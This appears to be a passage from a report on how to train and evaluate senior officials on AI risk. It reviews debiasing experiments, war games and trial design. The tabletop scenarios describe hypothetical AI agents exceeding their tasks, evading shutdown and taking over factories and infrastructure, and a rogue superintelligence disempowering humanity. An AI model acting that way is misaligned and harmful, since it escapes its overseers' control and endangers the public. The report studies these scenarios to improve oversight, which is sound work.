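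Cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice from an AI. Kahn and colleagues count 44 per cent of cadets' trials and 45 per cent of the public's as rejections of correct AI advice. Those figures probably overstate distrust, because the number of trials suggests that they include people who already had the right answer and so had no reason to switch. The researchers also say that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. The result still suggests that a lesson on resisting bad advice may do little to help people use good advice, so the two probably need separate exercises.

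### A disguised test weeks after training

All these participants knew their judgement was being tested, which may have made them more careful than they would be at work. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, avoided this problem by hiding the test. They trained graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school, to resist confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

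The training was a detective game that lasted 80 to 100 minutes. Players searched for a missing neighbour and faced decisions likely to elicit the bias. After each episode, experts explained the bias, and players learned how biased their choices had been and practised on new problems. One lesson was that, to test a rule such as "if P, then Q", it is better to look for a case of P without Q than to collect more cases of both.

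In an ordinary class, the students later solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. They had to decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day or withdraw at considerable cost. Two graphs together showed that the engine would almost certainly fail at that temperature, but the first alone left the danger unclear. Different teachers ran the game and the case, and nobody told the students that the two were connected.

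Of the 108 students who had not yet had the training, 72.2 per cent made the wrong choice and raced, compared with 58.8 per cent of the 182 who had. The difference of 13.4 points means training changed the decision of about one student in seven. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* described trained students as 29 per cent less likely to choose wrongly in its first printing. The journal's current abstract gives 19 per cent, which matches these figures, since 13.4 is 19 per cent of 72.2.

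The effect seems to have lasted for some weeks. Among students who had played 11 days before the case, 56.8 per cent raced, compared with 63.2 per cent of those who had played 43 to 52 days before. Chance could explain the difference, but the second group had only 57 students, too few to rule out that the effect was fading.

The main weakness is that students chose their own training dates. Those who signed up early counted as trained and those who signed up late as untrained, and students who sign up early may reason better. On a short test of whether people question their first intuition, the trained group scored higher, at 2.44 out of 3 against 2.18. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for that test and for grades, and the effect remained. They also looked only at the 50 students who had trained within a day of the case, before or after it, and who should therefore have been much alike. Half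 of those already trained chose to race, against 86 per cent of those not yet trained. This check is persuasive, but the group was small and the analysis had not been registered in advance. Nobody appears to have published a failed replication.

In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07, but not clearly more arguments against it. The training seems to have led them to make a weaker case for what they wanted to do, without making them look much harder for the danger. But some may have written their reasons to fit a decision they had already made.

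### Decisions by mayors and civil servants

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in Brazil that measured what elected leaders did in office, rather than their decisions in a racing case, where a mistake has no consequences. The experiment covered 1,818 municipalities. The researchers randomly selected 881 of them and invited their mayors, who were attending a national convention, to a 45-minute session on research into reminder letters for taxpayers. Several randomised trials have found that these letters, which are cheap to send, make people more likely to pay. A presenter explained how such studies work, described the letters and gave the results, and mayors took away a printed summary.

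Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials who knew about local taxes whether their town was sending the letters. In the comparison group, 32 per cent of towns were. Attending the session raised this share by 10 percentage points. Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors attended, so the average effect across everyone invited was about four points. The 10-point effect is for mayors who were willing to attend, and officials ordered onto a course by their department might respond less.

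The effect may have arisen because the mayors acted on the evidence, because they were hearing of the letters for the first time, or because they went home thinking more about tax. The last explanation is less likely, since Hjort and colleagues found no increase in another common tax policy, financial incentives for paying. The researchers also found that the towns' tax officials had changed their beliefs about the letters, although only the mayors had received the invitation. They could not rule out that a plain recommendation, with no research behind it, would have worked as well.

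In a companion experiment, 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, could pay to learn the findings of a study on programmes for young children. They offered the equivalent of about $36 on average, and more for larger studies. Most of those who learned a result moved their own estimate towards it, but about a quarter did not change theirs. A class of senior officials on any subject will probably include some people who do not change their views in response to evidence.

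*Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Chen and Naseer, 2023) describes an attempt to teach officials in Pakistan to judge evidence for themselves, which is harder than telling mayors about one policy. Econometrics is the use of statistics to study economic questions, and the training concentrated on how to tell a cause from a coincidence. According to the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*, the experiment took place at an academy for deputy ministers during the pandemic, when teaching was remote. A lottery gave some officials *Mastering 'Metrics*, an accessible book on cause and effect, and others a self-help book. Both groups had to summarise their book and write about how they would use it, so extra attention from the teachers cannot explain the difference between them.

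Mehmood (2022), in an earlier abstract with the same title, reports that the training raised scores in national exams on research methods and public policy by 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained official did better than roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the comparison group. Mehmood and colleagues found that officials recommended funding policies backed by randomised trials twice as often, and recommended three times as much money for them. Their recommendations for policies without such evidence did not change. The experiment therefore measured learning and behaviour, the second and third Kirkpatrick levels.

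That selectivity is the most useful part of the result for AI teaching. The officials changed their recommendations only where the evidence was of the kind they had learned to value, and did not become keener on spending in general. However, the percentages need care, because a doubling from 5 per cent to 10 would mean far fewer changed decisions than one from 40 to 80. The officials had also just written an essay on how they would use a book about randomised trials, so they knew which answers would please the organisers.

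A second experiment addresses part of this problem by measuring tax revenue, which, unlike a stated opinion, cannot rise because an official wants to please a researcher. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) registered it in a public database together with the first experiment. They randomly assigned tax officers to the same kind of training to test whether it increased the use of reminder letters and the amount of tax collected.

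### How close the experiments come to an AI course

The table rates each experiment against a three-day AI course for generals and senior civilians.

| Experiment | Seniority | Subject | Length of teaching | Real decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence training at defence colleges | Close: many officers near the rank of colonel, with civilian officials | Confidence in statements about world affairs | Two minutes | No |
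| Nine-country aircraft task | Distant: the general public | Reliance on AI advice | None; researchers measured existing knowledge | No |
| West Point aircraft task | Distant: cadets with an average age of about 23 | Reliance on AI advice | Military education, not assigned by lot | No |
| Detective game in Paris | Distant: students with an average age of 28 | Confirmation bias | 80 to 100 minutes | No, but students thought it was ordinary coursework |
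| Session for Brazilian mayors | Close in authority, but civilian and local | One tax policy | 45 minutes | Yes |
| Econometrics in Pakistan | Fairly close: civil servants who advise on policy | Judging evidence of cause and effect | One book and written assignments | Partly: recommendations on funding |

The two experiments about AI had the least senior participants, and researchers did not assign them any teaching. The trials with powerful participants were not about AI. Combining the results requires assuming that a general would act on a lesson about AI agents the way a mayor acted on a lesson about tax letters, which none of the studies tested.

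That assumption may not hold. The mayors learned about one cheap, well-supported measure that they could order as soon as they got home. A general may have no AI agent to approve for some time, will find the evidence disputed, and needs lawyers, technicians and superiors to agree. The Brazilian result is a better guide to simple steps that a course could recommend, such as ordering a rehearsal of the shutdown procedure for an agent already in use.

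About 10 in every 100 mayors who attended, and 13 in every 100 students who played the game, acted differently as a result. If an AI course did equally well, about three people in a class of 25 would make a better decision because of it. That could easily justify the cost if one of the three would otherwise have connected an unsafe agent to a command's network. But an organiser who followed up a single class would have little hope of telling three changed decisions from chance.

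A longer course might achieve more because it leaves time for practice and personal feedback, which Sellier and colleagues think may be one reason their game worked. But none of these experiments compared shorter and longer versions of the same teaching, so they give no reason to assume that three days would have many times the effect of 45 minutes.

These experiments also provide little evidence about restraint. The Brazilian trial counted a policy as a success when a town adopted it, and the main result from Pakistan was more funding for well-tested programmes. Only the racing case rewarded people for holding back when a tempting choice was dangerous, as a general must do when an impressive AI agent has not passed the right tests. Most of the trained students in that case still chose to race.

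## What war games and scenario exercises show

War games and scenario exercises let officials practise making decisions about AI in a crisis, which few of the training experiments did. They are good at showing which powers and information a government lacks. They provide much less evidence of what participants learn, because organisers usually record the discussion but not what participants knew beforehand or did afterwards.

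### How a tabletop exercise runs

A tabletop exercise needs a room, a written scenario and a few hours. Organisers give each participant a role, such as defence secretary, and a short account of what everyone knows at the start. Participants question a briefer, discuss their options and agree on a decision. At a set time the organisers reveal a new event, often called an inject, and participants must decide again. "War game" usually means an exercise about armed conflict, often with opposing sides, but many organisers use the two terms loosely.

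Suppose a class plays out a crisis with the AI agent from the earlier example. Participants play the general, the network's chief engineer, a lawyer and the supplier. Staff report that the agent has begun opening files that nobody asked it to open. Stopping it would leave the command without its main cyber defence for a day. Half an hour later, the class learns that the supplier runs a second copy of the agent on its own computers, so an order to stop the first copy leaves the second running.

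Organisers expect players to learn most from the discussion afterwards, because players busy with the next decision rarely ask why they made the last one. A facilitator can ask what each person knew at the time, which facts they ignored and who had the authority to act. The group should judge each decision separately from its outcome, because a general may have had good reason to stop an AI agent that proved harmless, or may have left a dangerous one running and avoided disaster by luck.

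### RAND's exercises on very advanced AI

RAND, an American research organisation, runs the "Day After AGI" exercises, which use a crisis to test how the US government would respond to very advanced AI. Each exercise lasts two hours, needs no preparation and has 10 to 16 participants. In many runs, the participants play the National Security Council's principals, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. The scenarios are set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

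*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a huge cyber attack strikes self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, investigators establish that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

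In every run, participants' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess about the attacker in the first hours could rule out the right response. Hugging Face faced a small version of this problem in July 2026.

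Participants also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Participants were much less sure how to shut down connected machines. In all four runs, they doubted that the government could shut down large numbers of them, and they did not know which to shut down first. They would have needed to know which systems were in use and to reach the companies that made them, some of which were abroad. In one run, participants pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks needed to issue orders. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and their members disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines.

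The finding on attribution is partly a product of the game's design, because RAND withheld the attacker's identity and participants were almost bound to ask for it. Participants' preferred responses also conflicted, and experienced people didn't know whether a shutdown was possible. These findings are more informative, but the players' ignorance doesn't prove that the government has no plan, since a specialist office may have one they had never seen. Officials who play the game should therefore leave with a list of questions to check at work.

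Current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the rest. One of the 12 players in the third run had government experience, compared with all 11 in the fourth. The fourth group most resembles the audience for an executive course, but Smith and colleagues do not report its decisions separately. They also chose many of the officials because of their work on AI or interest in it, so other senior officials might have been slower to consider a rogue agent.

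Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in RAND's series over about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play. That is about 13 players per two-hour run. If they shared the time equally, each would have about nine minutes to speak, minus time for briefings. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total at "hundreds" of simulations, but none of these figures measure how much anyone learned.

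The series is meant mainly for research. Notetakers record what players find hard to judge and what they wish they had, and RAND's analysts turn the notes into proposals. For example, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes better biological surveillance and early warning, closer monitoring of proliferation, and more intelligence and counterintelligence. Each proposal may be sensible, but players do not have to pay for the capabilities they ask for. A course could correct this by giving participants a fixed budget and having them drop one item for each one they add.

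### Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, a game about competition in AI, players can cause a crisis themselves, whereas in RAND's scenario they respond to one that others have caused. Teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and AI developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Government teams have to decide how far to support their companies and whether they can trust a rival's promise to slow down, while company teams have to balance their own interests against their government's.

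By 2024 the game's facilitators had run 43 games. They observed that races between players were destabilising and that players often reached international agreements that then came under strain. These patterns are worth discussing with officials who will advise on such agreements. However, the facilitators were assessing their own games. The rules also start players off as competitors, so the games are better evidence of how players behave in a race than of whether real governments would enter one.

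A course could use the game to let players feel the competitive pressure that AI company managers describe, which a crisis exercise tends to miss. After a player cuts safety testing to keep up with a rival, the facilitator can ask what evidence of the rival's restraint would have made the player keep the tests.

### The Ottawa workshop

On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop on AI and national security. The 30 or so participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. They received a background paper in advance. At the workshop, they considered five possible futures for 2030 instead of making decisions as one crisis unfolded.

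*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) builds its scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many organisations lead the field.

| Future in 2030 | What participants had to assume | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI has hardly improved, but it is more reliable and widely used. | Criminals and terrorists misuse it. |
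| Precarious Precipice | AI beats people at many computer tasks but not all. | A country adopts AI too slowly, or comes to depend on it too much. |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more companies or states each control an ASI. | They go to war. |
| Hyperpower | One company or state controls the only ASI. | It rules everyone else. |
| Rogue ASI | Nobody can control an ASI. | It disempowers or destroys humanity. |

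The workshop's main finding was that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including ASI within five years. Choices the organisers made beforehand strongly influenced that finding. They combined three uncertainties into 30 possible futures, only six of which involved ASI by 2030, but drew three of the workshop's five futures from those six. Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain that they preferred extreme cases because governments neglect them. This is a fair reason to spend time on those cases, but a participant could easily mistake three futures out of five for a 60 per cent chance of ASI by 2030.

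The workshop took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This helps serving officials speak freely, but outsiders cannot tell whether the intelligence officers found the extreme futures as plausible as the AI researchers did. Participants could comment on a draft, but the final text may not reflect all of their views.

The five futures are useful for testing a policy. Cass-Beggs and da Mota separate "no regrets" measures, which help in most futures, from "necessary bets", which mainly help in one. The "no regrets" measures include stronger cyber defences and plans for responding to AI incidents, while an international agreement able to prevent the creation of ASI is a "necessary bet". Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend starting on both kinds as soon as possible because the costs are "relatively modest", but they give no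 figures. Protecting a department's network and enforcing a worldwide ban would surely have very different costs, and a class should estimate both before accepting the recommendation.

The Rogue ASI story is harder to use for teaching because officials can't practise a response when nothing they do will matter. It ends with the destruction of humanity, and its premise is that once an ASI can outthink people, it is probably too late to stop it. A facilitator could stop the story a year earlier, when a developer asks for permission to train the system, and have the class decide what evidence to demand that the developer can control it.

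### A war game designed as an experiment

If every group hears the same story, organisers cannot tell which fact led to a decision. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) therefore varied the facts at random. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, government, intelligence or academia and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president as many small Chinese militia vessels confronted an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan.

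The president gave the teams three priorities, in order: protect American service members' lives, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis. In the first move, teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Some teams read that the weapon was highly accurate, while others read that it was not. The researchers also varied how well the crew had trained with it.

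In the second move, all the teams, whatever they had advised, learned that the president had used the weapon and that it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The researchers then varied China's reaction, so that some teams faced a China that wanted to escalate and others one that wanted to preserve the status quo.

China's posture affected what the teams did, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. This should worry course designers, because commanders should ask about accuracy and training before approving an AI system, and these experts were told both without having to ask. The West Point cadets described earlier did respond to how well an AI adviser had been tested, but they were identifying aircraft, with no political crisis to distract them.

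The experiment was too small to show that technical facts had no influence. Its observations are the 48 teams, not the 214 individuals in them. If half the teams read that the weapon was accurate, each group had 24 teams. For an action that about half the teams chose, the two groups would have had to differ by about 28 percentage points to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 15 points.

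Teams tended to persist with their first approach. Of those that chose aggressive actions in the first move, 94 per cent did so again in the second, compared with 65 per cent of those that had begun with actions to calm the crisis. Teams with more hawkish members might act aggressively throughout, or teams might defend a course because they have already chosen it. The game's results cannot show which explanation is right, but a facilitator can ask the class whether it changed its mind because of the new facts or only used them to justify its first decision.

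Designers can borrow two techniques from this experiment. They can give one team a well-tested AI system and another a poorly tested one, and reveal the difference only afterwards. If both teams make the same decision, the class will see that it ignored the test results. Designers can also ask each team to write down, before it decides, what level of accuracy would change its advice.

The president used the weapon in the second move whatever the teams had advised, so every team faced the same situation and the researchers could compare them fairly. But this also meant that a team's good advice against using it made no difference. A course meant mainly to teach consequences should let decisions change the story, while one meant to compare groups should keep the main events the same.

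### Language models as substitute players

Generals are hard to assemble for an exercise, so designers may want to use language models in their place. Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate whole teams in the same game. They ran 80 games for each version of the set-up and compared how often the models and the human teams chose each of 21 actions.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions as often as people did, within statistical error, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The oldest model came closest on this measure, so a more capable model is not necessarily a better stand-in for people. But a model can match people on most actions and still differ seriously on one. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to fire at the Chinese vessels, and telling it the president's priorities made it more likely to fire, even though one of those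 priorities was to avoid escalation.

The simulated discussions were also unrealistic. The players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the model that the players had to argue. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's decisions. This lack of realistic disagreement is a serious fault for a course, because participants learn partly from colleagues who see the problem differently.

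These models are more than two years old, and current ones may well produce better discussions, as Lamparth and colleagues expected. The general warning still applies, because small changes in the set-up altered the results. Asking a model to write out a discussion first, for example, made its choices more aggressive than asking directly for a decision. A designer can sensibly use a model to find gaps in a briefing, but should not assume that its decisions predict what a class would decide.

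### What exercises reveal and how they mislead

The strongest reason to use exercises is that they expose problems a lecture can hide. Officials who hear that an AI agent has an off switch may accept this without question. When they have to use the switch in a game, they discover that nobody at the table knows who may give the order. A department can check such a gap the next day, and the finding remains useful even if the game's scenario was far-fetched.

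Organisers also expect people to remember a decision they made under pressure better than they remember a slide. That is plausible, but neither RAND nor the Ottawa organisers report testing what participants remembered months later. Participants may remember the wrong thing, such as the robots in Los Angeles instead of the missing telephone list.

Players' decisions are a poor forecast of what they would do in office. In a game, they can close a port or shut down a power grid without real consequences or complaints from voters and superiors. Some players will therefore be bolder than they would be at work, while others may be more cautious because colleagues are watching. Designers can recreate some of the pressure of a real parliamentary committee by having players defend their decisions before a mock one.

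Facilitators also influence the result, often without intending to. They decide which remarks to follow up and when to end a discussion. In RAND's exercises, the facilitator plays the national security adviser, whom participants might naturally follow, and staff supply the options for discussion. If participants wrote down their own choices before anyone spoke, organisers could see how much the discussion changed those choices. Organisers could also have different facilitators run the same scenario and compare the decisions.

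Exercises are especially open to the objection that vivid stories make remote dangers seem likely. People tend to judge an event as more probable when they can easily picture it, and participants in an exercise spend two hours picturing it. Adding detail worsens the problem because it makes a story more convincing but less probable. If a story has five steps, each with an even chance of happening if the previous one did, the whole story has about a 3 per cent chance of happening. A sixth such step might make the story feel more complete, but would halve that chance.

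RAND's format does little to counter this effect. Each scenario presents an acute crisis that is also a "signpost" on the way to an AI-transformed world (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). The crisis usually worsens in the second turn. In the robot scenario, a player who demanded drastic action against AI agents in the first turn is always proved right about the culprit. Someone who attended several such exercises might learn to treat the most alarming explanation as the safest guess.

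Practitioners reply that scenarios are not forecasts. Cass-Beggs and da Mota acknowledge that some of their scenarios may seem unlikely, and ask readers to consider what would follow if those scenarios occurred. In one of them, the AI Stall, the feared superintelligence does not arrive. But they call it "highly unrealistic", and AI-assisted attacks still do serious harm in it. The AI Stall therefore shows officials a future without loss of control, but it does not show them a case where an alarm proves false.

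Smith and colleagues defend games as a way to explore a problem whose parts are not yet well understood. They ran the scenario with different groups to get a wider range of views, and planned further runs in which players might be able to identify an attacker quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the first four could show whether these advantages change players' decisions. The comparison would not correct an exaggerated sense of the danger, because the rogue agents would still be present in the second turn.

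A course can deal with this more directly by preparing several endings and drawing one at random. The apparent attack in the first turn might turn out to be the work of a rogue agent, a foreign state or a criminal gang, or the result of a faulty software update. If it was the update, a team that shut down the water system has done more harm than the fault did, and one that blamed China has caused a diplomatic crisis over a software error. Different tables could receive different endings, then compare their first decisions and see that the same evidence fitted all four explanations.

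The facilitator should also discuss probability separately from the story. Participants can write down their estimate of the chance of such an attack within five years, before and after the game. If the average rises from 10 to 25 per cent, the class should ask what new evidence it received. The invented attack is not evidence, but an expert's briefing or a colleague's argument might have given some people a good reason to change their estimate.

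## How an effect on decisions could be measured

An organiser could test whether a three-day course changes officials' decisions by assigning early places by lot and asking all the officials to judge the same staff papers three months later. If each official's place is drawn separately, about 350 officials would be enough to detect a modest effect. The UK government has run a similar trial on a five-day course for its civil servants.

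### From a lesson to a decision

The *Magenta Book*, the UK Government's central guidance on evaluation, advises evaluators to write down how each step of a programme should lead to the next. It also suggests listing reasons a step might not happen, since these show what an evaluation needs to check.

A course might teach that telling an AI agent not to delete files does not make it unable to delete them. This lesson affects a decision only if an official understands it, knows how far to trust the evidence for it, notices months later that a proposal relies on such an instruction, and acts on what they noticed.

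| Step | Measure | Why the step might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The official understands the lesson. | A knowledge test before the course and on the last day | The lecturer covered the point in one sentence. |
| The official's confidence fits the evidence. | Factual estimates and forecasts before the course and three months after it | The official learned to sound cautious, but not which claims hold up. |
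| The official uses the lesson without a reminder. | Staff papers with planted flaws, three months after the course | The official forgets the lesson, or doesn't recognise the problem in a new form. |
| The official acts on the lesson at work. | Records of questions, tests and approvals over a year | No proposal arrives, or somebody else decides. |

Measuring every step helps explain a disappointing result. If officials pass the knowledge test on the last day but miss the flaws three months later, they learned the material and then forgot it. If they fail the test, the organiser should look at the lecture first.

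### The four measures

The knowledge test needs questions that evidence can settle, such as the earlier one about what a 16-hour time horizon means. It should have two equally difficult versions, with half the class taking each version first, so that participants can't reuse remembered answers the second time. The test is the cheapest measure but also the least informative, because test scores are poor predictors of behaviour at work.

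For the second measure, an organiser can copy the surveys that Jeffrey Friedman ran at four defence colleges for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. A survey for an AI course could include factual statements, such as "METR timed people on most of its longest tasks", and forecasts, such as "An AI developer will report before June that one of its agents broke into another organisation's systems". The organiser can score answers to the factual statements immediately but has to wait to score the forecasts. The colleges gave Friedman class time in return for individual feedback to each student, and an offer of feedback might also attract generals.

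The survey needs 30 or 40 such statements. If it had only five, all about whether an AI incident would occur, the most complacent officials would score best if the spring passed without one, and the most alarmed would score best if it didn't. The organiser should also word the statements so that a worried person would tend to agree with half of them and disagree with the rest.

The staff paper comes closest to the decision that the course is meant to improve. Three months after the course, each official spends 40 minutes on a short request to approve an AI agent, then writes down a decision and what else they would want to know. The paper contains six planted flaws:

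- The team that built the agent measured the time it saves.
- The testers used no hostile documents.
- The test score comes from a different scaffold (the software around the model).
- One reviewer has to approve 200 actions an hour.
- Only the supplier can stop the agent at night.
- The 95 per cent success rate is for a single step, and the job has 20 steps. An agent that cannot correct its errors would finish only about 36 per cent of such jobs.

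Two markers count the flaws each official finds, without knowing who has taken the course.

Medical researchers have tested peer reviewers by planting errors in papers. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on weaknesses in scholarly publishing, describes a study that put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. Those who took part found, on average, about three or fewer of the nine errors in a paper. For one paper, the average was 2.58 and the standard deviation was 1.9, so an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations would have meant finding about 0.6 more errors per reviewer.

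Training may not have even that much effect. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, although the trials disagreed and the estimate was imprecise. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* suggests that it may be too late to teach researchers how to review once they are already reviewing papers. Generals might gain more from training because AI is newer to them than research papers are to reviewers, but organisers shouldn't assume that they will.

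Work records cover real decisions, but they are few and hard to interpret. The organiser can count how often officials ask about a test, demand a new one or withhold approval. Technical reviewers then have to read each file, with names and course dates removed, and judge whether the request was justified.

A trial that relied on such records would also have to be very large. Detecting a rise from 30 to 40 per cent in the share of officials who demand a justified test would take about 355 officials in each group. If only half of the officials received a relevant proposal during the year, each group would need about 710. The records are therefore better used as supporting evidence than as the main measure.

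### Informing and persuading

A persuasive course moves officials towards the teacher's view, while an informative one helps them judge better, whichever way their views move. A course on catastrophic risk can look successful because everyone leaves more worried, and a course on adopting AI because everyone leaves more enthusiastic, but neither change shows that officials learned anything.

To separate the two effects, the organiser can have officials judge sound requests as well as flawed ones. The figures below are invented.

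| Group | Held back the flawed request | Held back the sound request | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials still waiting for a course | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| After course A | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| After course B | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| After course C | 15% | 5% | 10 points |

Course A made officials more cautious about all requests, and course C made them more willing to approve all requests. Only course B taught them to tell good requests from bad ones. An evaluator who had used only flawed requests would have ranked course A first.

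Somebody still has to decide which requests are sound, and their policy views could influence that judgement. The organiser could ask one specialist who favours fast adoption and another who worries about loss of control, and use only the papers on which they agree.

A third paper, on a subject such as bridge repair, would show whether the course had simply made officials more critical of everything. Mehmood and colleagues included a similar check in their study of officials in Pakistan. Besides requests to fund a deworming policy, which trial evidence supported, they examined requests to renovate schools and orphanages, which were unrelated to that evidence.

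Participants may also give the answer they think the teachers want. According to the World Bank, the researchers in Pakistan countered this by telling all the officials, just before they chose a policy, that the rival policy was important for the modern economy. Anyone who wanted to please the researchers would then have chosen the rival policy, contrary to the expected result. A course organiser could randomly give some participants papers with a superior's note urging quick approval and others papers with a note urging delay.

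A successful course should also enable officials to state opposing arguments. Each official could write half a page for treating loss of control as an urgent priority and half a page against. Two readers, one from each side, would mark whether the half page for their side was fair, without knowing the official's own opinion. An official who considers catastrophe very unlikely could still get full marks. If an official leaves the course alarmed but cannot explain why a sensible colleague disagrees, the course probably taught only one side.

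Fluent writers will do well at this before any teaching, so without a comparison group the scores are weak evidence of the course's effect. The organiser can still record whether officials became more or less worried, but should not count either change as success.

### A wait-list trial

In a wait-list trial, everyone eventually takes the course, and a lottery decides who goes first. It would have five stages:

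1. The organiser invites more officials than the first courses can hold, and removes anyone who cannot attend on both sets of dates.
2. Everyone takes the knowledge test and the survey of estimates, and judges one staff paper.
3. A lottery gives half of them a place now and the other half a place a year later.
4. Three months after the first group's course, both groups judge new staff papers.
5. The organiser compares both groups' work records for the year, and then the second group takes the course.

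Four months would be long enough to wait for the staff papers. The wait for records needs to be longer, because many officials will not receive a proposal for an AI agent within four months.

The UK trial followed this basic design. The Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy Final Evaluation Report* describes a course in July 2025 that prepared civil servants to teach their colleagues how to evaluate policies. The trial's two main measures were participants' confidence in teaching the subject and the size of their network of contacts, and knowledge was a secondary measure. The trial shows that a government can hold a lottery for places on a short course, but its measures would not be enough for a course on AI risk because none of them covered participants' decisions.

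The study had 118 participants, according to Blumenau, who deposited a record of it. Before the lottery, the organisers rejected a few nominees who could not attend all five days. The order mattered because removing busy people from only one group afterwards would have made the groups different. If the lottery split the participants evenly, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more.

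*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that if the main purpose is to measure an effect, making some participants wait is ethical only when there is real doubt about the benefit. There is such doubt about AI courses, since a little knowledge may make people rely on AI more. Where places are scarce, some officials have to wait anyway. But a general who must approve an AI agent next month should get a place immediately, outside the trial.

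The wait can also distort the results. An official who expects to take a course in May might put off a hard decision until then, which would make the trained group seem to decide faster. Once the second group has taken the course, no untrained group is left for comparison, so the trial cannot measure effects that appear later.

The organiser should compare everyone who won a place in the lottery with everyone who did not, including winners who did not turn up. Leaving out the absent winners would remove the busiest officials from one group only.

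The plan should be published before the trial begins, as government guidance now recommends, according to the UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026). It should name one main measure, how much better officials separate flawed papers from sound ones, because using several makes a false alarm more likely. Four independent measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, have about a 19 per cent chance of producing at least one.

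Registering a trial late gives much less protection. Mehmood and colleagues reported results from their first experiment in August 2021 but didn't register it until December 2022, so the registration can't show that they chose their measures before they saw the data.

### How many officials the trial needs

The calculation depends on assumptions about the size of the effect and the errors that the organiser will accept. Suppose the course improves the main score by 0.3 standard deviations. The organiser wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the course has no effect. The number needed in each group is then:

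n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 175

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect size, detecting an effect half as large requires a trial four times as large.

The figure of 0.3 is a guess with some support. Friedman's two-minute text improved accuracy by a quarter of a standard deviation, but he measured the effect immediately. In the 17 studies of ordinary training that measured both learning and behaviour, the average effect on behaviour was 0.44. A three-day course might have a larger effect than a two-minute text, but participants would forget some of what they learned over three months.

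The trial has to be larger if the lottery assigns whole cohorts. Members of a cohort may resemble one another because they work in the same command or hear the same lecturer, so 24 of them provide less information than 24 unconnected people. If the correlation between members' scores is 0.05, which is slight, the number needed rises by this factor:

1 + (24 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.15

That gives about 375 people in each group, or 16 cohorts of 24. The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions.

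| Assumed effect, in standard deviations | People per group if the lottery assigns individuals | Cohorts per group, correlation 0.05 | Cohorts per group, correlation 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 36 | 54 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 16 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 6 | 9 |

An organiser who ignored the resemblance would wrongly think that eight cohorts per group were enough to detect an effect of 0.3. Some researchers make this mistake. *Applications and implementation considerations for stepped-wedge designs in sub-Saharan Africa* reviewed health studies that introduced a programme to one group after another. Of the 71 that reported a sample-size calculation, only 59 had allowed for the resemblance.

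Six cohorts is also a slightly optimistic estimate, because the formula is less accurate with so few, and seven would be safer. Choosing individuals by lottery doesn't avoid the problem completely, since the trained officials are still taught in classes. If sharing a class produces a correlation of 0.05 among their results, the number of officials needed in each group rises from 175 to about 275.

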